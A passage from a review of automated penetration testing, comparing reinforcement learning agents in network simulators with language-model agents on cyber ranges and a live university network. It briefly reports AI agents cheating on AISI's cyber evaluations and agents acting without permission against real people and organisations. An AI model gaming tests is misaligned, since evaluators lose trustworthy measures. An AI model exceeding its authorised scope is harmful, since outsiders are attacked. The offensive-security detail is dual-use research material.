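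"All" is a little too strong, because Simon and Mees say that one of the four, Deep Exploit, also attacks servers on the edge of a network, which is ordinary exploitation. The other three concentrate on what follows a break-in, and GAIL-PT's test on a real machine was about gaining higher rights. Four out of five is still a clear majority, but five agents are very few, and they don't describe a systematic search for others.

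The two reviews may cover largely different papers. None of the 11 agents appears among the 31 works in Curtis and Eisty's reference list, though some may be among the 58 studies they counted, since the list is too short to include them all. But Curtis and Eisty required peer review, which would have excluded Deep Exploit, a software project, and another of the four, Raijū, in the preprint form that Simon and Mees cite.

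Some work on post-exploitation also uses simulators. Simon and Mees note that CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, focuses more on lateral movement after a breach than on a complete penetration test. An agent trained in it starts at the point where Curtis and Eisty's list of attacking stages ends.

Ying and colleagues agree with Curtis and Eisty that research neglects post-exploitation, but disagree that it neglects reconnaissance. They divide automated security testing into work before and after exploitation. The first group includes language-model systems and three reinforcement learning papers, which they say focus on reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning and the first break-in.

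Ying and colleagues' remark that the field is confined to early stages is much weaker evidence than a count. It appears in a discussion of related work that explains why their own system is needed, and it cites only three papers. They also cite *Automating Post-Exploitation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 journal article by Maeda and Mimura. That article is a counterexample, as its title shows, but they list it under planning methods, so their description of the field depends partly on how they classified it.

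The share of papers that cover post-exploitation depends on whether privilege escalation counts as part of it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing*, an unsigned survey website, reports the phases covered by 69 papers, nearly all on language-model agents. It gives 46% for privilege escalation and 38% for post-exploitation, so it must leave some privilege escalation papers out of the post-exploitation count. Under the usual definition, which includes privilege escalation, the share for post-exploitation would be at least 46%.

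Other recent reviews don't settle the disagreement, because they classify papers in other ways:

- Alwabisi, in *AI in Penetration Testing*, maps 57 papers from 2015 to 2025. The background section lists post-exploitation as a phase, but the four research questions concern techniques, challenges, effectiveness and trends.
- Chen (2025), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning-Based Penetration Testing Methodologies*, a master's report, groups around 30 papers by algorithm. The main challenges it identifies are large networks, sparse rewards and adapting to change.
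- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing*, sort studies by their aims, the complexity of the simulated network, the attack operations they depend on, and how the scenario responds and varies.

None of this is evidence against a gap in coverage, because these reviewers weren't looking for one. But Chen's report covers only reinforcement learning, and it doesn't list neglected phases among the main challenges.

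### Three senses of coverage

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "cover". Wang and colleagues separate an attacker's actions from its objectives, and point out that the objectives shape the reward function and other measures of success. Two attackers with the same actions may behave very differently if one wants the fastest route to a sensitive host and the other wants to stay hidden for months. An agent can therefore cover a phase in at least three senses:

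1. It has actions for the phase.
2. It receives a reward for success in the phase.
3. Researchers score it on the phase when they evaluate it.

An agent can have actions for one phase but be rewarded mainly for another. Simon and Mees describe a system by Nguyen and colleagues with two agents, one that only gathers information about the network and one that only chooses exploits. Discovery doesn't directly earn a large reward, so Nguyen and colleagues pass the second agent's reward to the first. The first agent therefore learns mainly from whether the exploits succeed.

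The same difference exists in single-agent systems. For example, the agents in Becker and colleagues' work and in Schwartz's can scan, but they earn rewards only for capturing hosts. Simon and Mees object that rewarding an agent only for particular hosts devalues finding unknown weaknesses elsewhere. A client would want to know about those weaknesses too.

NASimJax shows how much the answer can vary for a single agent. The last column of the table gives the solve rate, which is the share of test networks on which the agent captures every sensitive host within the step limit.

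| Part of the attack | Has actions | Earns a reward | Counts towards the solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for hosts | Yes | 1 point for each new host | Only as a means |
| Scanning a host's configuration | Yes | No | Only as a means |
| Exploitation | Yes | No | Only as a means |
| Privilege escalation | Yes | 50 points on a sensitive host | Yes |
| Lateral movement | Shares the exploit actions | No | Only as a means |
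| Persistence and data exfiltration | No | No | No |

In the first sense, this agent covers scanning, exploitation and part of post-exploitation. In the second and third, it is mainly a post-exploitation agent.

None of the reviewers says which sense they mean, but their classifications give some indication. Curtis and Eisty seem closest to the third. They regard finding a path as discovery, so filing path studies under discovery makes sense if they classify a study by the result it evaluates.

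Simon and Mees classify agents by their goals, which is closest to the second sense. The agents they describe on real machines also gather information, and Deep Exploit attacks from outside, but this doesn't change the classification. Ying and colleagues use the first sense, describing what agents do as exploring networks and establishing footholds. They leave out the further movement that many of the same agents perform.

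| Review | Evidence | Reconnaissance | Post-exploitation | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis and Eisty | 54 papers tagged by phase | Neglected, with seven papers | Called underdeveloped, but not counted | Scored |
| Simon and Mees | Four agents run only on real machines | No finding | Said to be the focus of all four | Rewarded |
| Ying and colleagues | Three reinforcement learning papers cited | Covered | Neglected | Has actions |

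Some of the contradictions disappear once the senses of "neglected" are separated. Ying and colleagues can say that agents do reconnaissance because the agents scan, while Curtis and Eisty can find little research on it because few studies make information gathering their subject. The conflict over post-exploitation is harder to resolve. Many models include actions for privilege escalation and lateral movement, and in NASimJax escalation accounts for nearly all of the reward, so calling them neglected requires an argument about depth like the one Ying and colleagues make. In NASimJax, persistence and data exfiltration are neglected in every sense, because agents have no actions for them and so can't be rewarded or scored on them.

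## The case for concentrating on attack paths

Most researchers have built their simulators and agents around learning attack paths, but few have argued outright that agents should do this and leave the rest of a penetration test to people or other software. Some of the reasons for this focus appear in their papers, and others have to be inferred from what they chose to model.

### Why attack paths suit reinforcement learning

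Schwartz comes closest to stating the view. In the thesis, the agent decides "which scans or exploits to use against which machine and in what order", while other software can handle the details of each step, such as which port to contact. Schwartz points out that human testers already work this way. They use scanners to list the services on a machine and exploit libraries to launch the attack, so they can concentrate on these choices.

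These choices depend on each other, since the testers can't reach the accounting firm's file server without first breaking into the web server. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares penetration testing to games such as Go, in which trained agents have beaten human players. In both, each decision depends on the current state. But a Go program can easily play millions of games, while Zhou and colleagues concede that trial and error on real networks is expensive.

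Attack paths are also easy to score. A simulator can check at once whether an agent has the required rights on the sensitive hosts, and Zhou and colleagues reward their agent with the value of the hosts it captures minus a penalty for its actions. It would be much harder to write a formula for the quality of a report, or for the usefulness of the staff names on a firm's web pages. These researchers don't give ease of scoring as their reason for choosing the problem, but reinforcement learning needs a reward, and one is readily available here.

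None of this shows that the other phases matter less. Zhou and colleagues summarise a penetration test as gathering information, gaining access and erasing traces, yet their agent has no actions for erasing traces. They mention a wider range of attack tasks only as future work.

### The first agents

Schwartz trained three agents, two with Q-learning tables and one with a deep Q-network, on networks of 16 machines with five exploitable services. An agent had to break into at least three machines to capture the two sensitive ones. Schwartz trained each agent for two minutes on a laptop, then ran it 30 times on the same network, and did this for three network layouts. The deep Q-network agent captured both sensitive machines in every run. The Q-table agents did so in 90 to 100% of runs, depending on the layout.

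These solve rates partly reflect a generous limit of 500 steps. An agent choosing actions at random solved 40% of runs on one layout, 53% on another and 97% on the third. The rewards show the benefit of training much more clearly. The best possible score was 17, from 10 points for each of two sensitive machines minus 1 for each of three exploits. The trained agents' best runs scored between 15 and 17, while the random agent's best runs scored between −177 and −49.

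Two of the agents scored 17 on one layout, which is possible only without scans. They skipped discovery completely in those runs, as one would expect on a network they had already learned.

Larger networks were harder for the agents. All three at least matched random choice on networks of up to 18 machines. Beyond that, the deep Q-network and one of the two tabular agents declined quickly. The other tabular agent did well up to 33 machines but was worse than random at 43. Schwartz kept the training time at two minutes throughout, so longer training might have helped.

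Schwartz also kept the network at 18 machines and raised the number of exploitable services from 1 to 51. The agent can then scan each machine or try any of 51 exploits on it, which makes 18 × 52 = 936 actions. The deep Q-network did little better than random choice in this test, partly because it was slow, while one of the agents with tables remained close to optimal. In the earlier tests, the agents with tables had completed at least 170,000 episodes in two minutes, and the deep Q-network fewer than 5,000. Adding exploits slows a deep Q-network further, because each action needs its own output.

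Hu, Beuran and Tan (2020), in *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent choose among attack paths that other software had already found. They modeled a network with a web server, a file server and a workstation, using data on real servers from a search engine for Internet-connected devices. MulVAL then derived the possible attacks, and a search program listed every path to the workstation. The agent, a deep Q-network, had to pick the path that was easiest to exploit. It earned 100 points for reaching the workstation. Each vulnerability it exploited on the way earned the vulnerability's severity multiplied by its exploitability, divided by 10.

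Hu and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 variants of this scenario and tested it on 1,000 others. It picked the best path in 86% of cases and a workable one in the rest. Calculating that figure required knowing the best path in every test case, so some other method must already have found it. Learning would be more useful on computer networks with too many paths to list, but the search program would fail there too. As in other work with attack graphs, the agent did no reconnaissance or discovery. Hu and colleagues planned to pass the chosen path to existing attack tools but had not finished building this step.

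### The problem of too many actions

*Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (Tran, Akella and colleagues, 2021) explains that when a deep Q-network has thousands of actions to compare, many have similar values. This makes the choice of action unclear and training unstable.

The agent also has to try actions to learn what they do. The largest network in Zhou and colleagues' experiments allowed 2,700 actions. An agent choosing at random would pick a given action about once every 2,700 steps, but each episode lasted at most 2,000 steps. Most attempts brought no reward, because each network had only two valuable hosts, regardless of its size.

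Every action in NASim pairs a host with an operation (a scan, exploit or privilege escalation). An ordinary deep Q-network has one output for each pair, so M hosts and N operations require M × N outputs. Zhou and colleagues split the last part of the network into two branches, one for the M hosts and one for the N operations. The agent picks a host from one branch and an operation from the other, so the network needs only M + N outputs.

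| Hosts (M) | Operations (N) | Combinations (M × N) | Outputs after the split (M + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | 204 | 29 |
| 80 | 18 | 1,440 | 98 |
| 150 | 18 | 2,700 | 168 |

The split lets the agent learn more from each attempt, although it doesn't remove any combinations or make an untrained agent more likely to choose the right one. Suppose an exploit fails on the web server. An ordinary deep Q-network directly adjusts only the output for that exploit on that server. The split network adjusts its estimate for the server, which is part of 18 combinations, and its estimate for the exploit, which is part of 150. One combination belongs to both groups, so a single attempt affects 167 of the 2,700 combinations.

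The split also has a disadvantage, because what the agent learns from one host may be wrong for another. If the web server and a staff computer are equally attractive targets but need different exploits, an agent that picks host and exploit independently, with even odds, will mismatch them half the time. But both branches receive the current state, so the agent can learn to concentrate on one host at a time. It needs only one good combination in each state, which may be why the split works as well as it does.

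Zhou and colleagues first tested their agents on a network of 17 hosts, including a honeypot, a decoy that ended the episode if the agent broke into it. An ordinary deep Q-network never learned a good policy. A version with five published improvements, such as an extra reward for reaching states that the agent had failed to predict, needed about 1,000 episodes to learn one, or about 600 with the split added.

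The next experiment compared the two improved versions on larger networks without a honeypot. The split version learned reliably on 80, 120 and 150 hosts, in about 200, 300 and 400 episodes respectively. The version without the split handled 80 hosts but struggled at 120 and above. (The paper's list of scenarios gives the middle network 100 hosts, not 120.) Both versions had the same five improvements, so the difference is good evidence for the split itself. Network size is not the only difficulty, because both versions learned faster on 80 hosts without a honeypot than on 17 hosts with one.

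### A hierarchy of agents

Tran and colleagues divide the choice differently, without regard to what the actions mean. They number all the actions and have a separate agent choose each digit. With 1,000 actions, three agents each choose a digit from 0 to 9, and the digits 4, 3 and 7 select action 437. Three small neural networks with ten outputs each replace one with 1,000. The number of agents grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so six agents could cover a million.

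All the agents receive the same reward and learn from it separately. Actions 437 and 438 may have nothing in common, so an agent can't learn a general lesson such as "this host is worth attacking" from its own digit. Tran and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a method that needs very little domain knowledge.

They tested it in CybORG, a simulator in which many actions specify both the host the agent acts from and the host it acts on, so the number of actions grows much faster with network size than in NASim. The growth is closer to the square of the number of hosts by Tran and colleagues' formula, although they call it exponential. Their 50-host network has 1,326 actions, and their 100-host network has 4,646.

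On smaller networks, the hierarchy and a single deep Q-network both found the best policy, but the hierarchy found it faster and more reliably. With 60 and 70 hosts, the single network succeeded in only one run in four. With 100 hosts it made no progress, while the hierarchy of four agents began to improve after about 4,000 episodes and then approached the best policy.

Tran and colleagues also examined the three agents they had trained on the network of 50 hosts. The agents' internal representations of the state fell into nine clusters, which matched the nine private subnetworks, although the agents had never received this information. Each agent had also come to rely on only two or three of its possible digits. Three agents with three digits each can express at most 27 of the 1,326 actions. After training, the agents therefore needed only a tiny part of their repertoire, as one would expect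 if they had learned a single route through a single network. (Whether such a route is any use on unfamiliar networks is a separate matter.)

The method doesn't guarantee the best policy, because each agent's choices affect the others' rewards. Tran and colleagues expect it to work best on medium-sized networks with frequent rewards, and their simulator gave a small reward for every host the agents attacked successfully. Work on hierarchies continues, for example in *DYNAS* (2026), which presents a penetration testing framework based on deep hierarchical reinforcement learning.

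### Discovering the network along the way

In most of this work, the agent can choose any action from the start. Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, object that a real attacker's options grow as they discover new hosts. An attacker cannot scan or exploit a file server, for example, before finding it.

Human testers usually focus on whatever they have just discovered. To imitate this, Yang and Liu record the actions the agent has taken in the episode and combine this record with the policy's preferences. The agent learns how much weight to give the record in each situation. The record discourages the agent from repeating actions on hosts it has already dealt with and directs it towards the newly discovered part of the network.

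Yang and Liu compared their agent with the methods of Zhou and colleagues and Tran and colleagues in NASim, on networks of 8, 16 and 23 hosts. Every method learned the smallest network. On the larger ones, Yang and Liu's agent was stable, but some of the others learned faster. Simon and Mees conclude that it performs about as well as the earlier agents.

A second test addressed Yang and Liu's point more directly. They modified CAGE, a simulator from a 2021 research competition, so that each action became available only once its preconditions were met. Tran and colleagues' method quickly settled on a mediocre policy, while Yang and Liu's agent found a better one.

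*EPPTA* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2023) deals with a related problem, the agent's incomplete view of the network. It models the attack as a POMDP and gives the agent a module based on the standard belief update. According to Simon and Mees, it outperformed the methods of Zhou et al. and Tran et al. and learned NASim's largest benchmark network, which has 95 hosts and 3,515 actions. It is the only simulator-based agent in their comparison that accounts for partial observation.

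*EPPTA* also reports that the agent learns about 20 times faster than earlier agents. That figure includes the effect of Sample Factory, a software library for fast parallel training. Simon and Mees attribute the agent's success with so many actions mainly to this library and powerful hardware. The belief module may still help with partial observation, but the result on 95 hosts is not strong evidence that the module makes large action spaces easier to handle.

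### One path or several

Yang and Liu also criticise the goal of finding a single best path, because an agent that maximises one reward ends up attacking the same way every time, while a thorough assessment needs a range of attacks. They therefore gave their agent two goals in CAGE: to capture the target hosts in few actions and to gain higher privileges on as many hosts as possible.

The usual way to combine two goals is to add up their scores with different weights, but this can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third, the compromise, scores 4 on both. With equal weights, the first two average 5 and the compromise averages 4. With any other weights, one of the first two still wins. Yang and Liu instead measure how far a policy falls short of the best known score on each goal, and try to minimize the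 larger shortfall. The first two policies each fall short by 10 on one goal, while the compromise falls short by 6 on both, so this method selects the compromise. In their experiment, it produced a better set of policies than adding up the scores did.

Schwartz's thesis suggests another answer to the criticism. The client could repair the weaknesses on the path the agent found, then retrain the agent to find the next path. Each round would give the client a specific list of repairs. But someone would have to update the simulated network each time, and the agent would still report only weaknesses on a profitable path.

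How much this matters depends on the agent's purpose. To train automated defences, Tran and colleagues want realistic attackers, and Yang and Liu want varied ones. Hu and colleagues' system suggests attack paths to students on security courses. An agent for these purposes doesn't have to write a report or study a firm's staff, so concentrating on paths is reasonable. It is harder to defend if the agent is meant to replace a tester whose client expects a list of every weakness.

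### How far the results can be compared

The table lists the largest network on which each group tested its agent, along with the number of actions on it.

| Agent | Simulator | Hosts | Actions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Early version of NASim | 43 | 258 | MDP |
| Zhou and colleagues | NASim | 150 | 2,700 | MDP |
| Tran and colleagues | CybORG | 100 | 4,646 | MDP |
| Yang and Liu | NASim | 23 | 322 | MDP with several goals |
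| *EPPTA* | NASim | 95 | 3,515 | POMDP |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a ranking. Zhou and colleagues' network has more hosts than Tran and colleagues' but far fewer actions, because the two simulators define actions differently. Schwartz's agents are also the only ones that failed to learn the network listed for them.

Simon and Mees consider comparing agents one of the greatest problems in reviewing the field. Researchers use different simulators, scenarios, rewards and goals, and some modify a simulator before using it. Simon and Mees argue that the most important obstacle is missing code. Without the code, nobody can check details such as whether an agent really had only a partial view of the network. Some researchers test their agents against earlier ones, but Simon and Mees call the results questionable because the conditions differ from the original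 experiments.

Published results show that the name of an algorithm is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Schwartz's deep Q-network solved every run on 16 machines, but an ordinary deep Q-network failed on 17 hosts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and on 16 in Yang and Liu's. All three groups used some version of NASim, but the later tasks had about twice as many actions and included privilege escalation, and Zhou and colleagues also added a honeypot.

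Reports on Zhou and colleagues' own method differ even more. They describe it as stable on 150 hosts, while Yang and Liu found it unstable on 16. Different settings could explain the disagreement, or Yang and Liu may have had to rebuild the method from its description. Zhou and colleagues offer their data only on request, and Tran and colleagues do the same with their code.

The most reliable results are therefore comparisons within a single study, such as Zhou and colleagues' test with and without the split, or Tran and colleagues' test of the hierarchy against a single network. Both support the claim that dividing up the choice of action helps on large networks. They don't show which way of dividing it is better, because none of these studies compares the two fairly on networks of 100 hosts or more.

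They also do not show that reinforcement learning is better than planning, since the planner that Sarraute and colleagues published in 2012 already handled simulated networks of about 100 hosts.

Simon and Mees propose testing the existing methods in the same environment under the same constraints. Becker and colleagues, in a paper published the same summer, did this for three standard algorithms (A3C, Q-learning and DQN), running them on the same scenarios in an extended version of NASim. Their comparison answers part of the objection but leaves out the specialised agents that have handled the largest scenarios.

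## The case for language-model agents in the missing phases

Agents trained in simulators receive the result of each action in a ready-made form, such as a list of the services on a host. Human testers have to extract the same facts from tool output, web pages and error messages, then explain them to a client. Reconnaissance, post-exploitation and reporting involve a lot of this work with text, so some researchers expect language-model agents to perform better in these phases. In such an agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) plans the steps, writes commands for software tools and reads their output.

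*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that older planners can't interpret unstructured information or write specific commands. These planners either work on oversimplified networks or produce abstract plans that a person has to carry out. *APT-Agent* similarly argues that reinforcement learning agents need experts to build the environment and design the reward, while language-model agents can attack real machines with less preparation.

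But in a test described by He and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about hacking competitions and solved only 19.5% of actual competition tasks. Newer models solve far more of these tasks, but a model's knowledge of a phase is still weak evidence that it can carry the phase out.

### Three kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers three designs that are easy to confuse.

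Most researchers in this field, including Schwartz as well as Zhou and colleagues, trained small policies, which pick from a fixed list of actions and learn only from rewards in a simulator.

Other researchers use a language model without further training on security tasks. They give it instructions and tools, and it can write any command, including wrong ones. Its performance depends on its general training and on the software around it, which runs its commands and keeps notes.

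The remaining design is a language model that researchers train further by reinforcement learning on security tasks. The reward depends on a result that a program can check, such as whether the model has gained administrator rights or found a "flag" (text hidden on the target). *Pentest-R1* (He et al., 2025) describes a model trained in two stages. The first stage uses more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines and rewards the model for steps that resemble the expert's. This is closer to imitation than to trial and error, because the model never interacts with a target. In the second stage, the model attacks practice challenges and learns from the results. *Pentest-R1* reports that the model performs much worse without the second stage.

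Both stages use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1, the mean is 0.25, so training reinforces the success and discourages the three failures. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would find a success in only about 8% of groups of eight. He and colleagues consider this the main remaining obstacle, because successful attacks are rare and resetting a real target after every attempt is expensive. Rare rewards also hinder small policies, but their simulators run thousands of actions per second.

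*Pentest-R1*'s model completed 24.2% of AutoPenBench, a set of 33 exploitation tasks. Another model, xOffense, learned only by imitating 1,000 walkthroughs and completed 72.7%. The training data and task settings differ, so He and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, but the figures don't show that reinforcement learning is the better way to train a language model.

The best result for this kind of training comes from PrivEx-LLM, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It escalated its privileges in 95.8% of tests on Linux machines within 20 rounds, nearly matching Claude Opus, a much larger model from Anthropic, at less than a hundredth of the running cost. Its training rewarded success, speed and the quality of its information gathering, and penalized invalid or repeated commands. Its actions, rewards and evaluation all cover privilege escalation but no other phase.

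### From the first scan to a copied file

*APT-Agent* reports results for the reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration phases. The system uses GPT-4o without further training. At each step the model picks a phase and writes a command, other software runs it, and the model writes a short summary of the output, marked as success or failure. The attempt ends when the agent copies a particular file from the target or uses 30 steps in one phase.

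The target was a virtual machine deliberately built with many vulnerabilities. The researchers ran the agent ten times against each of seven services on the machine, and it succeeded in 59 of the 70 runs (84%).

| Service | Successes in 10 runs | Steps in reconnaissance | Steps in exploitation | Steps in exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Remote login (encrypted) | 9 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
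| Remote login (unencrypted) | 8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Web server | 7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Chat server | 7 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Database | 9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| File sharing | 9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

On average across the seven services, exfiltration took 44% of the steps, exploitation 37% and reconnaissance 19%. The researchers explain three of the 11 failures, all of which happened after the break-in. In one, the agent kept repeating commands while looking for the file. In the other two, it opened a session on the machine but failed to connect to it. Simulators that treat access as a single yes-or-no value cannot represent such errors.

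Reconnaissance was easy in the *APT-Agent* tests because the agent received the target's address at the start and had only one machine to examine. It succeeded so consistently that the designers saw no need to keep a record of it between steps. When the agent had to guess a service's password, the right one was on its short list. The tests also excluded privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence, so the only post-exploitation step they covered was copying one file.

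Much of the success came from the software around the model. In a separate set of runs, 16 of the 53 attack modules the model selected did not exist, and a correction program replaced ten of these with working ones. Without this program, the success rate fell from 84% to 71%. Without the record of earlier commands, it fell to 66%, and without either, to 54%. Two older systems using the same model scored 49% and, for PentestGPT, 19%, but PentestGPT was designed to work with a human partner, and the researchers restricted that partner's help.

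### How far agents get on test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on cyber ranges, which are networks of working machines built for practice attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete attack by a model. AISI published further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's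 Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Published in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not given | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |

By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Complete runs raise the averages. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's nine incomplete attempts averaged about 15.

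AISI can't tell from these figures why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for that step or because it could not sustain a long plan. A second range, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial plant. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the plant's office systems, but the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

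These attacks cover much more of post-exploitation than *APT-Agent*'s tests do. AISI describes "The Last Ones" as running from initial reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, but the agent starts with access to the network, so its reconnaissance takes place inside it. Nearly the whole chain, including the break-ins on further hosts, therefore counts as post-exploitation under the usual definition.

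The ranges are also easier than most real networks. They have no defenders, an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that an attack path exists. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) suggests how much defenders matter. Language-model attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended ranges, depending on the setting, and in 0% to 55% when language-model defenders were added. In one scenario the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 hosts.

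In July, AISI also reported cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may not reflect the skill the tests were meant to measure. By late October it had listed no newer capability results on these ranges, and the figures do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers a larger open test, with 15 real web applications and eight company-like networks containing 156 internal hosts. The six systems tested found weaknesses that the designers had not included in the benchmark, including some previously unknown ones in popular software. An agent in NASim cannot do this, because the simulator contains only the weaknesses someone put there. This is probably the clearest advantage of language-model agents in the discovery phase.

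### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and ten paid professionals test the same university network of about 8,000 hosts. In their own agent, ARTEMIS, a supervising language model assigns others to examine several targets at once. Another component checks each finding before the agent submits it.

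Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical complexity. The complexity score depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). A tester who exploited the weakness earned D + E, while one who only confirmed it earned D − 0.2E. If D was 3 and E was 5, exploiting the weakness earned 8 complexity points and only confirming it earned 2. Further movement through the network earned points only if it led to another finding.

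The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. Its findings scored higher than the winner's for severity (54 points against 44) but lower for complexity (41 against 67). Lin and colleagues observe that the best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to go deeper, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. In one case it reported minor faults in a remote-control tool but missed a far more serious one that eight of the ten professionals found. It missed this fault partly because it could not operate graphical interfaces. With enough hints, ARTEMIS found each of four weaknesses it had originally missed, so it had more trouble recognising them than exploiting them.

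The experiment also tested one part of reporting, whether the submitted findings were valid. Nine of the better version's 11 submissions (82%) were valid, compared with 55% for the other version. Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid submissions. Some of the agent's errors came from misreading text, although reading text is supposed to be its strength. For example, it took a web server's standard success code as proof that it had logged in, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Lin and colleagues didn't score how well anyone explained a finding or advised the client.

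This was the most realistic of these experiments, but it was small. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

### Cost, repeatability and dependence on providers

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the version that came second among 15 contestants used several expensive models and cost $59 an hour. The $18 version came seventh, which is still a good result for the money.

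On AISI's ranges, one full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An expert working 20 hours at $60 an hour would cost $1,200. But none of these four models reliably completes the attack, so the saving is smaller than it appears. Schwartz trained each small policy in two minutes on a laptop, though only for a simulated network.

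The same agent can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. He and colleagues cite a study that ran one scenario 100 times with each of several agents, whose success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. The way researchers count attempts therefore makes a large difference:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in three attempts | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 2% |
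| 85% | Over 99% | 61% |

Benchmarks that score an agent on the best of several attempts favour erratic agents, but a company comparing this year's test with last year's needs consistent results (last column). A small trained policy gives more repeatable results because its designers can make it always choose the action with the highest estimated value.

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so testers depend on a service that can change or refuse the job. Two of the systems that Lin and colleagues tried refused outright, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without refusals. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, so customers using the public versions may not get the same results. Models with downloadable weights avoid this dependence. AISI notes that users can also run them privately without sending data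 to the provider, which matters when the data describe a client's weaknesses. But these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in AISI's tests.

An agent that can write any command can also act outside the agreed scope, whereas a small policy in a simulator has no action that reaches beyond the simulated network. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the scope on the university network, where staff watched every session. But in a 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI found that some agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations.

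### Combining a language model with a planner

Small errors add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" had the same independent chance of success and allowed no retries, completing 30% of attacks would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and completing 70% would require about 99%. Real agents can retry, but PentestEval, by He and colleagues, reports the same pattern. Agents averaged 0.41 out of 1 on separate stages, with the lowest scores, about 0.25, on deciding what to attack and writing exploits. Fully autonomous systems completed fewer than 6% of whole tests.

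Wang, Shi and colleagues studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, performed penetration tests. It often abandoned a promising attempt for an unrelated one, repeated work, or skipped the investigation and went straight to an exploit. Even its basic scans differed between sessions. To prevent these problems, they built CheckMate, in which a classical planner keeps track of the attack and the language model handles the text.

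The planner lists every action whose preconditions the known facts satisfy. The model picks one, carries it out, and translates the output into new facts for the planner, although simple rules do the translation when the output has a fixed format. In the accounting firm's network, the first scan would add the fact that a web server exists, and the planner could then list actions for examining web servers. Unlike Core Security's planner, CheckMate can start with just an address and add facts as it goes.

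Wang, Shi and colleagues tested CheckMate and Claude Code on 120 targets and recorded how many of 11 milestones each attempt reached. CheckMate gained an ordinary user's access in 88% of attempts, and they report that it improved success rates by over 20% compared with Claude Code alone. On 20 tasks that both systems completed, CheckMate took 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68 on average, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. Claude Code failed at least one of three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks.

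The last four milestones are finding a way to escalate privileges, gaining administrator rights, moving laterally, and obtaining credentials or private data. But each target contains a single vulnerable application and may offer no way to reach these milestones. The experiment provides good evidence that a planner helps with discovery and exploitation, but little evidence about whether it helps with the later phases.

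A system called Incalmo divides the work the other way round. Its language model makes the overall plan, and specialised programs carry it out and record the results in an attack graph. In tests reported by He and colleagues, it succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated company networks, while the best single agent succeeded on three. On the university network, however, Lin and colleagues found that Incalmo stalled in early reconnaissance and produced no findings, which they blame on its rigid task structure. One failed run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the more of the attack a fixed structure controls, the more the system depends on its designers having foreseen the network, as a small policy does.

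### Does this close the phase gap?

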